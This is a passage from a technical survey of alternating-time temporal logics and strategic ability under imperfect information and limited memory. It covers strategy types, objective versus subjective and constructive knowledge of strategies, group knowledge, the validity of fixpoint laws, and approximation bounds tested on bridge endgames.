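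| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Goals use four temporal operators:

- Xφ ("next"): φ is true in the next state.
- Gφ ("always"): φ is true now and in every later state.
- Fφ ("eventually"): φ is true now or in some later state.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ is true now or later, and φ is true in every state before that.

In ATL, each temporal operator must come directly after a coalition, as in ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fφ. A larger language, ATL*, allows any combination of temporal operators. Bulling and Jamroga illustrate this with a James Bond who can kill the villain Blofeld infinitely many times but not once and for all, so he can enforce GF dead but not FG dead.

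A collective strategy s_A consists of one strategy for each member of A. Let out(q, s_A) be the set of all paths that start in q and can occur if the members of A follow s_A while everyone else acts freely. Then

⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ is true in q if there is a collective strategy s_A such that γ is true on every path in out(q, s_A).

The agents outside A now play the part that the environment played for navigability.

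Suppose the carriage is at 0 and both robots can see where it is. Neither robot alone can bring it to position 1, because the other might keep it still by always making the same choice. But robot 1 can keep it away from position 1 by waiting at 0 and pushing at 2, so ⟨⟨1⟩⟩G¬pos1 is true. Together the robots can bring it to any position if one always pushes and the other always waits.

The goal φ may itself be about ability. For example, ⟨⟨crew⟩⟩G⟨⟨pilot⟩⟩F landed means that a ground crew can make sure that the pilot never loses the ability to land. When the inner formula is evaluated, the pilot may choose a new strategy, and the crew no longer has to follow its earlier one. Bulling and Jamroga point out that agents also lose their earlier observations then, even if they have perfect recall. In ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F⟨⟨a⟩⟩Gp, the agent uses its memory to reach a state where ⟨⟨a⟩⟩Gp holds, but then has to keep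 p true as if its history began there.

### Four types of strategy

In the original version of ATL, a strategy may depend on every state visited so far. This assumes both perfect information and perfect recall. Schobbens (2004), in *Alternating-time logic with imperfect recall*, studied agents with limited memory, and his labels for the resulting strategy types have become standard:

| Type | An agent's choice may depend on |
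|---|---|
| IR | all the states visited so far |
| Ir | the current state |
| iR | everything the agent has observed so far |
| ir | what the agent observes now |

The types iR and ir require an indistinguishability relation for each agent. An agent must have the same actions available in indistinguishable states, since otherwise it could tell them apart by their available actions.

The ir strategies are the memoryless strategies of the earlier sections, and the iR strategies are the recall strategies. Histories in ATL contain only states, whereas those of Deuser and Naumov also contain the agent's actions. This does not affect what an agent can achieve, because the agent can work out its past actions from its strategy and its past observations.

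With perfect information, memory doesn't affect which ATL formulas are true, although it does for ATL*. With imperfect information, memory matters even for a simple "eventually" goal. In the five-room example, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩Fz is true in room x for iR strategies but false for ir strategies.

Only the coalition is restricted to uniform strategies. As *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* explains, agents outside it are unrestricted. The coalition must therefore succeed even against opponents who happen to act as if they could see everything.

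### Objective and subjective ability

Bulling and Jamroga next limit what the robots can see. Robot 1 sees only the colour of the floor it is standing on, so it cannot tell position 0 from position 2. Robot 2 sees only the texture, so it cannot tell position 0 from position 1. The carriage is again at 0.

Robot 1 can no longer keep the carriage away from position 1, because it would have to wait at 0 and push at 2. But it can keep the carriage away from position 2 by pushing at 0 and 2 and waiting at 1, since a carriage that starts at 0 then moves only between 0 and 1. However, robot 1 doesn't know that this strategy will succeed, because the carriage might already be at 2.

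There are therefore two ways to define ability under imperfect information. In both, the coalition needs a uniform collective strategy s_A.

- Objective ability: γ is true on every path in out(q, s_A), where q is the actual state.
- Subjective ability: γ is true on every path in out(q′, s_A), for every state q′ that at least one member of A cannot distinguish from q.

Robot 1 has the objective but not the subjective ability to avoid position 2. Objective ability is enough for an agent that gets its strategy from someone better informed. Bulling and Jamroga give the examples of a garbage-collecting robot that runs its manufacturer's program and a student who follows a supervisor's hint.

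The robots have the subjective ability to achieve some goals. For example, together they know how to bring the carriage to position 1, because it gets there from any position if one robot always pushes and the other always waits.

The difference can also depend on memory. In *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, Jamroga (2015) describes a man at a shooting gallery who knows that a rubber duck is in one of two cells, but not which. He can shoot left, shoot right or look into the cells. After looking, he returns to the starting position, where the two cases again look the same.

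If the duck is on the left, the man has the objective ability to hit it with his next action, using the strategy "always shoot left", but not the subjective ability. With perfect recall, he has the subjective ability to hit it eventually, because he can look first and then shoot. Without memory, he lacks this ability because he would look again and again.

Bulling and Jamroga's example of a goal that requires memory is to bring the carriage to position 1 and keep it there, but the robots in their model can do this without memory. Robot 2 always pushes, and robot 1 pushes only at position 1. The carriage then moves from position 0 to 2 to 1, where both robots push and it stays.

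One goal that does require memory is to move the carriage away from position 0, then bring it back and keep it there:

⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩F(¬pos0 ∧ FG pos0)

Without memory, each robot makes the same choice every time the carriage is at 0, so the carriage either never leaves or leaves again after every return. With perfect recall, robot 1 can push for three rounds while robot 2 waits, which takes the carriage once around the ring. Each starting position produces a different sequence of colours and a different sequence of textures, so both robots then know where the carriage is. Robot 1 pushes it on to 0 if necessary, and from then on both wait. This plan works from every starting position, so the robots have the ability subjectively as well as objectively.

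### Knowing that a strategy exists

ATL cannot express what agents know. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge added knowledge operators to it in *Cooperation, Knowledge, and Time*, and called the result alternating-time temporal epistemic logic (ATEL). The formula K_aφ means that agent a knows φ, and it is true in a state q if φ is true in every state that a cannot distinguish from q. ATEL can also express goals about knowledge. For example, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F K_bφ means that coalition A can make sure that b eventually knows φ. In *Tractable Multiagent Planning for Epistemic Goals*, van der Hoek and Wooldridge use ATEL to plan for such goals.

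K_a⟨⟨a⟩⟩γ does not mean that a knows how to achieve γ. Jamroga and Ågotnes illustrate this in *Constructive Knowledge* with a bank robbery example adapted from Schobbens. In state q0, a banker sets the code of a safe to 0 or 1, which leads to q1 or q2. The robber r, who cannot tell q1 from q2, then types a number. The right number opens the safe, and the wrong one locks the robber in the vault.

The first difficulty is that ATEL keeps the perfect-information strategies of ATL. In one of these, the robber types 0 in q1 and 1 in q2. So ⟨⟨r⟩⟩F open is true in q0, and since the robber recognises q0, so is K_r⟨⟨r⟩⟩F open. But the robber cannot follow this strategy without knowing the code.

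Allowing only uniform strategies removes this difficulty but leaves another. Suppose the banker has set the code to 0, so the state is q1. The uniform strategy "type 0 in both q1 and q2" opens the safe from q1, and "type 1 in both" opens it from q2. So ⟨⟨r⟩⟩X open is true in both states under the objective reading, and K_r⟨⟨r⟩⟩X open is true in q1. The robber knows that some uniform strategy would open the safe, but doesn't know which. Oddly, in q0 the robber lacks the ability to open the safe, but gains it as soon as the banker sets the code.

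The order of the quantifiers explains the difference:

- K_a⟨⟨a⟩⟩γ: for every state q′ that a considers possible, there is a strategy that enforces γ from q′.
- Know-how: there is a strategy that enforces γ from every state q′ that a considers possible.

Philosophers describe the first as knowing a strategy de dicto and the second as knowing it de re. Jamroga compares this to the difference between knowing that someone is a murderer and knowing who the murderer is.

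Together with the failure of uniformity, this gives four levels of ability, each of which implies the next:

1. The agent has a uniform strategy and knows that it will succeed.
2. The agent knows that some uniform strategy will succeed.
3. Some uniform strategy will succeed, but the agent may not know this.
4. Some way of behaving will succeed, but perhaps no uniform strategy prescribes it.

The robber has only the fourth level of ability in q0. In q1, the robber has the second level but not the first.

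### Constructive knowledge

For a single agent, the subjective reading of ⟨⟨a⟩⟩γ expresses the first level directly. But if every ability operator is read subjectively, it is hard to describe an agent who has a winning strategy without knowing it, or a strategy that one agent can carry out and another can identify.

Jamroga and Wiebe van der Hoek addressed this in 2004 with alternating-time temporal observational logic. They added labels to each ability operator for the agents who identify the strategy and the kind of knowledge those agents have. For example, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩_{K(b)}γ means that A has a uniform memoryless strategy for γ and that agent b knows it will succeed. Jamroga and Ågotnes found the resulting family of operators too complicated and tried to express the same meanings with separate operators for knowledge and ability.

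Their solution is to evaluate formulas at sets of states instead of single states. For a nonempty set of states Q,

⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ is true at Q if there is one uniform collective strategy s_A that makes γ true on every path from every state in Q.

A further operator, written 𝕂_a here, expresses constructive knowledge. The formula 𝕂_aφ is true at q if φ is true at the whole set of states that a cannot distinguish from q. The name comes from constructive mathematics, where proving that something exists requires producing an example, just as the agent here has to produce a strategy.

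In q1, the ordinary formula K_r⟨⟨r⟩⟩X open is true because each of the robber's two possible states has a suitable strategy. But 𝕂_r⟨⟨r⟩⟩X open is false because no single strategy works in both q1 and q2. The formulas 𝕂_a⟨⟨a⟩⟩γ, K_a⟨⟨a⟩⟩γ and ⟨⟨a⟩⟩γ express the first three levels of ability.

The operators also combine. The formula K_a𝕂_b⟨⟨b⟩⟩F win means that a knows that b knows how to win, though a need not know b's strategy. By contrast, 𝕂_a𝕂_b⟨⟨b⟩⟩F win means that a can identify a strategy that b also knows to be winning.

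Ordinary knowledge is a special case of constructive knowledge, since K_aφ is equivalent to 𝕂_a⟨⟨∅⟩⟩(φ U φ). The goal φ U φ requires only that φ be true now. The empty coalition has no choices, so there is no need to find one strategy that works from all the states a cannot distinguish, and the formula holds when φ is true in each of them.

Unlike ordinary knowledge, constructive knowledge allows 𝕂_aφ to be true when φ is false. At the set {q1, q2}, the robber has no strategy that opens the safe in the next step, so ¬⟨⟨r⟩⟩X open is true there. Hence 𝕂_r¬⟨⟨r⟩⟩X open is true in q1. But ¬⟨⟨r⟩⟩X open is false in q1, where typing 0 opens the safe. Jamroga and Ågotnes show that this cannot happen when φ has the form ⟨⟨B⟩⟩γ.

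Another approach is to name strategies in the language. *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (2014) uses variables for strategies, so that "there is a strategy" can come either before or after "the agent knows". *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (2014) can similarly express that one group has common knowledge that a particular strategy of another group will succeed.

### What it takes for a coalition to know a strategy

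With several agents, it is not obvious whose uncertainty matters. Three standard notions of group knowledge give different sets of states from which the strategy must work:

- Everybody knows: the states that at least one member cannot distinguish from the actual one.
- Common knowledge: the states that one can reach from the actual one by any number of such steps, each using some member's uncertainty. Everybody knows the fact, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on.
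- Distributed knowledge: the states that no member can distinguish from the actual one. These are the states still possible after the members pool their information.

Subjective ability, as defined above, uses "everybody knows". Suppose the half-blind robots want to keep the carriage away from position 1. The carriage is at 0, so waiting forever would work. But robot 2 thinks the carriage may be at 1, so not everybody knows that this strategy will succeed. The robots have distributed knowledge that it will, because robot 1 can rule out position 1 and robot 2 can rule out position 2, which leaves only position 0.

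Jamroga and Ågotnes use a card game to distinguish "everybody knows" from common knowledge. Robots a and b each get one card from a deck of an Ace, a King and a Queen. Normally, the Ace beats the other two cards and the King beats the Queen. Robot a may swap its card for the remaining one, while robot b may change the rules so that the Queen beats the Ace. The robots win as a team if a ends up with the better card.

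Suppose robot a has the Ace and robot b has the Queen. One winning strategy is for a to keep an Ace or a King and for b not to change the rules. Both robots know this will work, a because its Ace beats either card b might have, and b because its Queen loses to either card a might have.

But the robots have no common knowledge of a winning strategy. As far as b knows, a may have the King, in which case a would think that b may have the Ace. Repeating this reasoning leads to all six possible deals, and no uniform strategy wins in all of them. If a has the Queen, a must swap it when b has the King but keep it when b has the Ace, and a can't tell which card b has.

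The appropriate notion of group knowledge depends on how the agents can coordinate. Agents with common knowledge of winning strategies need little further communication. If they have agreed on an order of preference among all collective strategies, each can pick the first one they commonly know to succeed. Distributed knowledge is enough if the agents can talk before they act. The model does not have to include this conversation, so the formula shows only that their combined information is sufficient.

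Pooling information at the start also differs from sharing it throughout, because after the initial pooling each member must carry out its part using only its own observations. A coalition that shares everything all the time is, according to Jamroga, effectively a single agent.

The agents who identify a strategy need not be the ones who carry it out. Jamroga and Ågotnes describe a company that cannot tell three phases of the market apart, and two consultants who can each recognise a different phase. In the phase that neither recognises, the consultants can pool their information to identify it, then tell the company how to succeed. In one of the other phases, the company must wait and then start production. It cannot carry out this plan on its own because it has no memory and the phases look the same to it. The consultants can still help by advising it to wait and then advising it again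 one step later.

All these notions concern knowledge of the state. Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, also consider what agents know about each other's strategies. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, a player who knows a partner's strategy can learn something from the partner's move. The partner may have to know that the player knows the strategy before the move is safe.

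### Navigability as an ability

To compare A ▷ B with ATL, we first need to turn Deuser and Naumov's transition systems into concurrent game structures. Their agent, a, keeps its actions. Since a system may be nondeterministic, we add a second agent, nature, which chooses among the possible results. Each view becomes a proposition that is true in the states of its class. Let ⋁B mean that at least one view in B is true, and let Q_A be the set of all states in the classes in A. Then, for memoryless strategies,

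A ▷ B is true exactly when ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F⋁B is true at the set Q_A.

This uses Jamroga and Ågotnes's definition of truth at a set, so one uniform strategy must work from all of Q_A. If A contains a single class, this is the same as subjective ability in any state of that class.

If A contains several classes, subjective ability in every state of Q_A is a weaker condition than A ▷ B, because the agent may use a different strategy for each class. With perfect recall, the two conditions are equivalent by the union principle, so A ▷ B is true exactly when "if ⋁A, then ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F⋁B" is true in every state, with ability read subjectively.

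For memoryless strategies, no ATL formula that uses only the views as propositions can replace A ▷ B. In the earlier six-state system, {p, q} ▷ {g} is false because p and q lead to two look-alike rooms, w1 and w2, that require different actions. If q led to w1 instead, "always 0" would work from both p and q, so {p, q} ▷ {g} would be true.

Yet every ATL formula keeps its truth value in every state, because ATL does not name the actions and the views do not distinguish w1 from w2. From q, the agent still enters one of two look-alike rooms, where one action leads to g and the other to the sink. Adding K_a and 𝕂_a does not make the change detectable, because the agent can recognise q.

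It would help to add a third agent, an engineer e who has to program the robot without knowing in which state of Q_A its owner will switch it on. If Q_A is one of e's indistinguishability classes, then A ▷ B is true exactly when 𝕂_e⟨⟨a⟩⟩F⋁B is true in the states of Q_A.

ATL can express much that navigability cannot, including goals that the agent must maintain, the powers of coalitions, and abilities to gain or preserve other abilities. It can also distinguish states in the same class. In the five-room example, "always 1" leads to z from a2 but not from a1. For an agent without memory, the objective reading of ⟨⟨a⟩⟩Fz is therefore true in a2 and false in a1, whereas {a} ▷ {z} is false regardless of the state.

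Of the two extensions of navigability, only the constrained statement A ▷_B C has a counterpart in ATL, the "until" formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(⋁B U ⋁C) evaluated at Q_A. (If an action has no outcome in some state, one can make it lead to a sink.) A ▷_n B has no counterpart because each version of ATL fixes one type of memory for all its formulas, so a single formula cannot state that a journey is possible with two memory states but not with one.

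## Which laws of ability survive uncertainty and forgetting

The versions of ATL disagree about what an agent can do in a particular system, and they also disagree about which formulas are valid. Bulling and Jamroga compared them by testing laws that hold for agents with perfect information. The most important is the fixpoint law:

⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fp ↔ p ∨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fp

A can eventually achieve p, written ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fp, exactly when p is true now or A can force the next state to be one where it can eventually achieve p. With perfect information, this law lets a computer find strategies step by step. The computer starts with the states where p is true and repeatedly adds every state from which A can force the next state to be one already on the list. When another round adds nothing, the list is a fixpoint and contains all the states where ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fp is true.

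The law combines three implications, which fail for different reasons:

- Arrival: if p, then ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fp.
- Joining: if ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fp, then ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fp.
- Splitting: if ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fp, then p ∨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fp.

Arrival holds for objective ability but not for subjective ability. If p is true in the actual state, but is false and stays false in another state that looks the same to the agent, then the agent has no strategy that it knows will achieve p.

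### Joining a first move to a later plan

Joining is the counterpart of Transitivity for navigation. It is valid for a single agent with perfect recall if we read ability subjectively. The agent makes its first move, sees which class it has entered, and follows the strategy it has for that class.

Without memory, this fails in the shooting gallery. The man can look into the cells, and if he sees the duck on the left, "always shoot left" will hit it after he returns to his starting position, and likewise for the right. So he can ensure that in one step he will know how to hit the duck, although he now has no memoryless strategy that he knows will hit it.

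Under the objective reading, Joining fails even with perfect recall. A counterexample is the bank robber, who has the objective ability to open the safe only once the banker has set the code. Objective ability guarantees only that each state in the intermediate goal has its own winning strategy, but Transitivity requires a single strategy that works from all of them. Bulling and Jamroga make the same point with a gallery in which a second agent hides the duck. Perfect recall does not help there either if the man cannot look before he shoots.

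An example adapted from *Approximate Verification of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (Jamroga, Knapik and colleagues, 2019) shows a further difficulty for coalitions. Nature moves the system from a starting state, which both agents recognise, to one of four states. Agent 1 then plays a or b while agent 2 plays x or y, and a wrong pair of actions leads to a sink.

| State | Pairs of actions that reach the goal |
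|---|---|
| q1 | (a, x) |
| q2 | (a, x) and (b, y) |
| q3 | (a, x) and (b, y) |
| q4 | (b, y) |

Agent 1 cannot tell q1 from q2, or q3 from q4. Agent 2 cannot tell q2 from q3. In q1 and q2, both agents know that (a, x) will reach the goal, and in q3 and q4 both know that (b, y) will. So in all four states the coalition has the subjective ability to reach the goal.

Yet it has no strategy from the start. Agent 1 must play a in q1 and therefore also in q2, so agent 2 must play x in q2. Agent 1 must play b in q4 and therefore also in q3, so agent 2 must play y in q3. But agent 2 cannot tell q2 from q3. Perfect recall doesn't help, because the agents have seen nothing earlier that would distinguish these states. So under subjective ability, Joining is a law only for single agents with perfect recall.

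### One agent, no memory

The five-room example shows that, for objective memoryless ability, Joining is not valid in systems with only one agent. This contradicts Bulling and Jamroga's remark that both Arrival and Joining are valid in such systems.

Let p be true only in z, and let the agent be in a1. If it plays 0, it moves to y. From y, the strategy "always 1" takes it through a2 to z, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩Fp is true in y and ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X⟨⟨a⟩⟩Fp is true in a1. But ⟨⟨a⟩⟩Fp is false in a1, because the agent would have to play 0 in a1 and 1 in a2, and strategies must be uniform even under the objective reading.

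With perfect recall, the remark is correct. If there is only one agent and transitions are deterministic, a strategy produces exactly one path from the actual state. The agent can follow any path by counting its steps, so it can always join a first move to a later path. The mistake does not affect the paper's theorems. The five-room example gives a simpler proof that Joining is not valid for objective memoryless ability, because it needs no second agent.

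### Losing an ability by using it

Splitting is valid for objective ability. If a strategy is sure to achieve p from the actual state and p is not true yet, the rest of the strategy is sure to achieve p from whichever state comes next.

For subjective ability, Splitting fails with or without memory. In another variant of the gallery, the cells are open at first, and the man sees that the duck is on the left. The cells then close, and he has to shoot without looking again. At the start he knows how to hit the duck, because "always shoot left" works. One step later, his state looks the same to him as the one with the duck on the right. No strategy works from both states, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F shot is now false.

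This happens even to a man with perfect recall, because his history starts again when ATL evaluates the inner formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F shot.

### Possible outcomes and larger coalitions

Another law connects what can happen with what all the agents can do together:

¬⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F¬p → ⟨⟨Agt⟩⟩Gp

Here Agt is the set of all agents. The empty coalition has no choices, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F¬p means that p will eventually become false whatever anyone does. Under the law, if this is not inevitable, all the agents together can keep p true forever. Together with its converse, which is valid under every reading, the law makes the two formulas duals.

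The law holds for objective ability with perfect recall. If p is always true on some path, the agents can jointly follow that path by counting steps. Without memory, they may not be able to. Bulling and Jamroga give the example of an absent-minded husband who cannot tell whether he has already kissed his wife that morning. She gets angry if he does not kiss her, and suspicious if he kisses her more than once. There is a possible path on which he kisses her exactly once, but under a memoryless strategy he kisses her either every time or never.

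The case of the husband also refutes a version of Joining for "always". He can kiss his wife now, and from the resulting state the strategy "never kiss" would keep her happy forever. But he has no memoryless strategy that keeps her happy from the start, even though he is the only agent in the system.

The law of growth, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fp → ⟨⟨A ∪ B⟩⟩Fp, can fail for subjective ability, even though the larger coalition has all the actions of the smaller one. Bulling and Jamroga's definition of subjective ability requires a strategy to succeed from every state that at least one member considers possible, so a new member can add states to this set. Suppose that p is true, that a knows this, and that b cannot rule out a state where p is false for ever. Then ⟨⟨a⟩⟩Fp is true and ⟨⟨a, b⟩⟩Fp is false, although Bulling and Jamroga cite the law as valid under all their readings. The law does hold if the coalition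 can pool its knowledge, because a new member can then only rule states out.

The next table shows which laws are valid under each reading. Joining is for a coalition with one member.

| Law | Perfect information | Objective, recall | Objective, memoryless | Subjective, recall | Subjective, memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Joining | yes | no | no | yes | no |
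| Splitting | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Duality | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Growth | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

### Why more capable agents obey more laws

Every law in the table holds with perfect information, and every law that holds without memory also holds with memory. Bulling and Jamroga prove more generally that any valid formula of ATL or ATL* stays valid when agents gain memory or perfect information.

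Perfect information is the special case of imperfect information in which every class of indistinguishable states has only one member. So any system that refutes a formula for agents with perfect information also refutes it for agents with imperfect information. Every law that holds for agents with imperfect information therefore also holds for agents with perfect information.

The proof for memory unfolds a system into a tree. Each state of the tree is a history of the original system, so it contains everything an agent with perfect recall could remember. A memoryless agent in the tree can therefore do exactly what an agent with perfect recall can do in the original. So if a formula fails in a system for agents with perfect recall, it also fails in the tree for memoryless agents. The tree is usually infinite, so this proof does not settle whether the same order holds for finite systems alone.

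Subjective ability always implies objective ability, but each reading has laws that the other lacks. This is possible because almost no formula of the form ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ is valid by itself. The interesting laws connect one ability with another, and strengthening the notion of ability makes both the "if" part and the "then" part harder to satisfy.

Splitting holds only for objective ability. Another law holds only for subjective ability. If agent a knows that agent c can, in one step, bring about a state in which a can achieve p in one more step, then a and c together can eventually achieve p. Under the subjective reading, c has one suitable action for each class of states that c cannot distinguish, and a then has one for each class that a cannot distinguish, so these choices form a uniform strategy. The law fails under the objective reading when a is the robber and c is an accomplice who can only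 wait. After the accomplice has waited for a step, the banker has set the code and some number will open the safe, but they have no strategy for finding it.

### When memory makes no difference

With perfect information, memory has no effect on which formulas of plain ATL are true. In a finite system, the states where ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fp is true can be computed in stages, starting with the states where p is true. In each state added later, A can fix actions that are certain to lead to an earlier stage, so it doesn't need to remember the past. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gp, A only has to choose actions that keep the system in states where ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gp is true. Bulling and Jamroga extend the result to infinite systems by showing that the same fixpoint describes the states where the formula is true for agents with and without memory.

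ATL* can express goals for which this no longer works. Bulling and Jamroga describe a robot that can leave its base to clean or to deliver a parcel, and returns after either task. A memoryless robot does the same thing every time it is at the base, so it cannot do both:

⟨⟨a⟩⟩(F clean ∧ F delivered) is false.

But it can clean and then be in a position to deliver, since the inner formula allows it to choose a new strategy:

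⟨⟨a⟩⟩F(clean ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F delivered) is true.

The implication from the second formula to the first is a law for agents with perfect information only if they also have perfect recall.

| Change in the agents | Valid formulas of ATL | Valid formulas of ATL* |
|---|---|---|
| They gain memory, with perfect information (Ir to IR) | the same | more |
| They gain memory, with imperfect information (ir to iR) | more | more |
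| They gain information and keep the same memory | more | more |
| They gain information but lose memory (iR to Ir) | more | some gained, some lost |
| Their ability is subjective instead of objective | some gained, some lost | some gained, some lost |

The fourth row shows the main difference between the languages. In plain ATL, information matters more than memory, because an agent that sees everything does not need memory. In ATL*, perfect information and memory each add laws that the other does not. An agent with perfect information but no memory obeys Arrival, Joining and Splitting, while no agent with imperfect information obeys all three. An agent with memory obeys certain versions of the robot's law. For example, under subjective ability, if it can reach a state where it knows that it has achieved p and can still achieve q, it can achieve both p and q.

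### Memory that starts again

Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici, in *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities*, study this loss of memory in inner formulas and propose an alternative.

Their main example is a version of the earlier shell game in which a shuffler hides the ball in one of two shells while a guesser watches. At the start, the guesser knows how to win. But once the shells are closed, the two possible states look the same, and a guesser whose history begins there has no winning strategy. So the following formulas are both true at the start:

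- ⟨⟨guesser⟩⟩F win
- ⟨⟨shuffler⟩⟩F¬⟨⟨guesser⟩⟩F win

The guesser can win whatever the shuffler does, and yet the shuffler can deprive the guesser of the ability to win.

The effect matters for any specification about giving someone an ability or taking it away. Bulling and colleagues mention a robot footballer that has to pass the ball so that a teammate can score, and a voter who wants to ensure that nobody can coerce her. In such cases the agent may need what it observed earlier.

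Their alternative, called truly perfect recall, evaluates formulas at histories instead of states. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ is true at a history h if A has one uniform strategy that makes γ true on every continuation of every history that some member of A cannot distinguish from h. The guesser still knows where the ball is when the shells close, so the shuffler can no longer take away the guesser's ability.

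For perfect information, this change makes no difference to any formula of ATL*. Bulling and colleagues found, to their surprise, that it makes no difference for objective ability either. Objective ability requires success only from the actual history, so all the relevant continuations share the same beginning, and remembering it does not help the agent tell them apart.

For subjective ability, every formula that is valid under the standard reading remains valid with truly perfect recall, and some other formulas become valid too. For example, if an agent knows that p will be true in the next state whatever anyone does, then in the next state it knows that p is true. This law fails under the standard reading for the man in the gallery with closing cells. He knows that the duck will still be on the left after the cells close, but once they have closed, he no longer knows where it is.

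Bulling and colleagues use a different formula to show that there are new laws: if an agent can keep p true for ever, then it still can in at least one possible next state. In their proof, they overlook a limitation they point out elsewhere in the paper. Histories in ATL contain only states, so even truly perfect recall does not include the agent's own actions. Suppose action α leads to a win and action β to a loss, each through an intermediate state, and the agent cannot tell these intermediate states apart. The agent can avoid losing by playing α. One step later, it must choose a new strategy without remembering that it played α, so it no longer knows that it is safe. The same example refutes Splitting. Both laws fail here only because the state does not include the agent's last action, which a modeller can add, as Bulling and colleagues note.

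Truly perfect recall makes it computationally harder to check whether a formula is true in a given system. For formulas about single agents, checking takes exponential time under the standard reading, but with truly perfect recall, each further level of nested abilities can add another exponential to the running time.

Resetting memory also complicates the tree argument for subjective ability. In an ordinary unfolding, a man who has looked and returned to his starting position is in a state that records what he saw. If a formula about his abilities is then evaluated in that state, he keeps information that he would lose under the standard reading. Bulling and Jamroga solve this by attaching new trees that start from each state he might confuse with his present one. They call the result a pando, after a forest in Utah whose trunks share one root system.

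### Approximating ability with fixpoints

Without the fixpoint law, the step-by-step method for finding strategies is unreliable. Jamroga and colleagues show that, for subjective memoryless ability, it wrongly includes states where p is true but the agent does not know it, because Arrival fails. It also wrongly omits states such as the first one in the gallery with closing cells, because Splitting fails.

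Other fixpoint formulas cannot solve the problem in general. *Alternating Epistemic Mu-Calculus*, by Bulling and Jamroga, adds fixpoint operators to the single-step part of ATL. This language can express some abilities that ATL cannot, but Jamroga and colleagues report that it cannot express all the memoryless abilities of ATL. For perfect recall, Dima, Maubert and Pinchinat prove in *The Expressive Power of Epistemic μ-Calculus* (2014) that no formula built from knowledge, single-step and fixpoint operators has the same meaning as ⟨⟨a⟩⟩Fp.

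Jamroga and colleagues therefore compute two approximations, a lower bound and an upper bound. The agent has the ability if the lower bound is true and lacks it if the upper bound is false. Otherwise, the question remains open.

The upper bound is true if the agent knows that it could achieve p with perfect information. This is a necessary condition, because every uniform strategy is also a strategy for an agent with perfect information.

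The lower bound builds a strategy one class at a time. For a single agent, it works as follows:

1. List the classes in which p is true in every state.
2. Look for a class that is not on the list and an action that the agent can repeat there until it enters a listed class. This must work from every state of the class, and the agent must not enter any other unlisted class on the way.
3. Add the class to the list, fix the action for it, and return to step 2 until there are no more classes to add.

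Different classes have no states in common, so an action fixed at one stage never conflicts with an action fixed at another. Together, these actions form a memoryless strategy that the agent knows will succeed. For coalitions, the sets of states used to define "everybody knows" can overlap, which is why the agents in the four-state example could not combine their plans. Jamroga and colleagues use common knowledge instead, because it divides the states into sets that do not overlap.

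The method lets the agent repeat an action because states in the same class may be at different distances from the goal. Suppose one action leads from r1 to the look-alike room r2, and from r2 to the goal. An agent that repeats it is sure to reach the goal, in one step from r2 or two from r1. A method that required every state of the class to reach the list in exactly one step would miss this strategy.

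In the five-room example, the bounds for reaching z without memory are:

| Room | Lower bound | Actual subjective ability | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | no | no | yes |
| a1, a2 | no | no | yes |
| y | no | yes | yes |
| z | yes | yes | yes |

The lower bound misses y. "Always 1" leads from y through a2 to z, but a2 looks the same as a1, where this strategy fails. The agent therefore knows at y that the strategy will succeed, but no longer knows this in a2. Jamroga and colleagues prove that the lower bound can succeed only if there is a strategy that the agent would still know to be winning at every point before it reaches the goal. When the goal is to reach y, the bounds agree in all five rooms, because playing 0 in x, z, a1 and a2 works from every room.

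Jamroga and colleagues tested the method on the last tricks of simplified bridge games. The declarer sees her own hand and her partner's, and has to win more than half of the remaining tricks. With 16 cards in the deck and four in each hand, the model had about 618,000 states. The lower bound took about six minutes to compute and the upper bound less than a second, and together they gave a definite answer for all 20 random deals. MCMAS, which computes an exact answer, did not finish within 48 hours even with three cards in each hand.

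The researchers then made the declarer absent-minded, so she noticed the cards on the table only at the end of each trick. With three cards in each hand, the bounds settled 80% of the deals. When the researchers replaced the repeated action in the lower bound with a single step, the bounds settled only 35% of a similar set of deals, and the lower bound did not establish a winning strategy in any of them.

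## Proof systems for alternating-time logic and the limits of computation

For agents with perfect information, the fixpoint law is the core of a complete proof system for ATL. Van Drimmelen and Goranko (2006), in *Complete axiomatization and decidability of alternating-time temporal logic*, combined it with a few laws about single steps and two induction principles. Most of this system is unsound for agents with imperfect information.

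### Axioms for perfect information

Besides the tautologies, the system has four axioms about single steps:

- Some outcome: ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X⊤.
- No impossible outcome: ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩X⊥.
- Joint control: ¬⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X¬φ → ⟨⟨Agt⟩⟩Xφ.
- Superadditivity: ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xφ ∧ ⟨⟨B⟩⟩Xψ → ⟨⟨A ∪ B⟩⟩X(φ ∧ ψ), where A and B are disjoint.

The first two hold because every choice of actions leads to a next state. Under Joint control, if φ could be true in the next state, all the agents together can make it true. Superadditivity lets two coalitions pursue their goals at the same time. The coalitions must be disjoint, because an agent who can turn left and can turn right cannot do both at once.

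The remaining four axioms extend these laws to longer periods:

- Fixpoint for "always": ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gφ ↔ φ ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gφ.
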